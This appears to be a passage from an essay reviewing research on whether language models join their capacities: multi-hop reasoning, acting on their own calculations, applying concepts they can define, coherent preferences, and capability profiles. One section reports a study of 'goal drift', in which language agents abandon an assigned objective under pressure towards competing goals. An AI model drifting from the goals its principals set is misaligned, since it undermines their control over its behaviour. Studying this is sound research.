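A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to a mismatch between the lower and upper layers. The lower layers correctly identified the middle entity. The upper layers then had to apply the second fact to it, but for facts outside the practised set, they had only learned to output an answer that the lower layers had already found. The model had therefore stored the second fact in a form it could use to answer a direct question, but not a question that combined two facts. This is a mechanical example of what Stich described, information that one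 process can use and others can't.

If the diagnosis is right, letting the model use the same layers twice should help, because the layers that look up facts could then do so for the middle entity. Zhang and colleagues built such a model, and it combined facts from outside the practised set much better. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that other researchers have also found the second step to be the bottleneck and improved results by making models process their input repeatedly.

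Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce the connection. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (pieces of words) of general text. They then told the models the birth years of three people and which other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing, and lost most of this advantage when the researchers added irrelevant text. These models hadn't had the later training that teaches commercial models to reason in writing, so the result shows what models learn from general text but is little evidence about the products people use.

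### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Success on a combined question can be as misleading as failure. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly without knowing her birth year, because her name often appears near "United States". To exclude such shortcuts, they removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

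Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside a small Llama 3 model for the middle step of two-step problems. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the opposite showed up in its internal activity before the Spanish did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it often got the year right without any detectable sign of the director. It may have learned to go straight from the film to the year, in which case it didn't join two capacities. But their method can miss information that a model stores in another form, so the model may still have identified the director first.

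A model can also succeed because it has practised the combined task. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on more than 10,000 of their four-step questions, and its score rose from 26%, about the level of guessing, to 54%. The model could have learned one new skill rather than how to connect its old ones. But people also learn to coordinate their abilities through practice, and a pianist's hands are no less coordinated because she practised with both. It matters more whether the connection works for new combinations. Training on these questions also improved results on six other tests of reasoning and mathematics, by 7.4 points on average, which suggests that the models learned something more general.

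The best evidence would come from testing models on facts they have never seen together. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught models invented facts and then asked questions that required combining them. The models, which included GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the middle step, but could succeed in combining an invented fact with a real one. They can't have memorised the answers to questions that depended on an invented fact, so this success shows that they have some ability to join two pieces of information.

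### Saying the right thing and doing it

On Bianchi's view, an agent's executive system should make her conclusions guide her actions. Thomas Schmied and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) with a problem like choosing between slot machines. The player has to balance using the machine that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay more. A standard rule scores each machine by its average payout plus a bonus that is larger the less often the player has tried it, and the player picks the machine with the highest score.

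The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It calculated correctly 87% of the time. But when its calculations were correct, it chose the machine with the highest score in only 21% of cases, and the best of the machines it had already tried in 58%. Reinforcement learning on the task narrowed the gap between its calculations and its choices.

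This is better evidence of poor joining than a wrong answer to a combined question, because the correct scores were already in the text and the model only had to pick the largest. But Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and a newer model trained extensively on long tasks may do much better.

In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues found a similar gap between defining a concept and applying it. The models they tested correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology about 94% of the time, but often failed to recognise, produce or edit examples. GPT-4o, for instance, explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

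One objection is that the model is just bad at finding rhymes. People who can define a sonnet often can't write one, and we don't conclude that their minds are divided. The last step makes this objection less convincing, since the model could apparently recognise the mistake but didn't use that ability while writing. However, recognising a bad rhyme is easier than finding a good one. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give the model a list of candidate words, ask it to judge each one, and then ask it to complete the poem from the list. If it judged them all correctly and still chose a bad one, difficulty finding rhymes wouldn't explain the result.

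### Coherent preferences and steady goals

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models have consistent aims. They asked models to choose between many pairs of possible outcomes, then looked for a single scale of value that would explain each model's choices. No such scale fits a model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models had fewer of these cycles, and a single scale fitted their choices better.

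If stable priorities make a system more of an agent, as Shea thinks, this is evidence that larger models are closer to being agents. But the choices were hypothetical. The woman at Shea's buffet undermines herself by making trades, while a model that only answers questions makes no trades. It could have learned consistent answers from the human-written text it was trained on, without those answers affecting anything else it does. Forcing a choice between two outcomes can also make an indifferent model appear to have a preference.

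*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests the connection directly and reports a gap between the preferences that models express and what they do. The gap appeared consistently across a range of recent models, but the researchers couldn't afford to test the latest ones. They also allow that such preferences might influence behaviour in situations they didn't try. If the finding holds, these models are roughly like the disconnected robot with the accurate camera, because they have consistent preferences that don't reliably guide what they do.

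Unity over time needs a different test, in which the system has a reason to abandon its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave language agents a goal and later exposed them to pressure towards competing ones, to test for "goal drift", an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. All the models drifted to some extent, but the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

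Testing whether a model resists a competing goal comes closer to testing commitment in Bratman's sense than METR's measurements of task length do. But the original instruction may still be in the text the model reads at every step, so the model may be following that instruction rather than keeping to its own plan. An experimenter could remove the instruction once the model had made its plan, leave only the model's own notes, and see whether it still resisted the competing goal. The test would also need to include a good reason to change course, since a system that never reconsidered would pass a test of persistence without being any better at planning.

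### Profiles of capability

These tests each cover only a few capacities. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) measured 18 capabilities in each of six AI systems, including kinds of memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. They compare the method to finding out how high an athlete can jump. We can predict whether she will clear the next bar if we know that she can jump two metres, but not if we know only that she cleared 85% of her attempts.

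To find such levels, Prunty and colleagues had a language model use written criteria to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question in a large collection of existing tests demanded of each capability. They then estimated the level of demand at which each system's performance broke down. They also asked 410 employees how important each capability was for their work, and combined their answers with the estimated levels into a score for how well a system suits a task.

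The suitability scores can hide a missing capacity. If a score weighted memory and planning equally, a system at level 5 in one and level 1 in the other would get the same average as a system at level 3 in both, though the first system might be useless for a job that needs both capacities at once. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a system meets the minimum demands of a task, and recommend using them to choose which systems to try out.

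The profiles also reflect how well a system joins its capacities, because a single question can require several of them. A system that joins them badly will get some of these questions wrong, which lowers its estimated levels. This makes the profile a better guide to performance but makes failures harder to diagnose, since a low level for planning might mean that the system plans badly or that it can't plan with what it remembers.

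A researcher could separate these explanations by estimating the system's level on each capability only from questions that depend mainly on that capability, and then predicting its results on questions that combine several. If the system did as well as predicted on the simple questions but consistently worse than predicted on the combined ones, the likely problem would be how its capacities are connected. The researcher would have to choose the combinations carefully, because developers train their models on the common ones. Prunty and colleagues warn that a deployed system will very probably meet combinations of demands that no test included, and those are the cases where knowing how its capacities are joined would be most useful.
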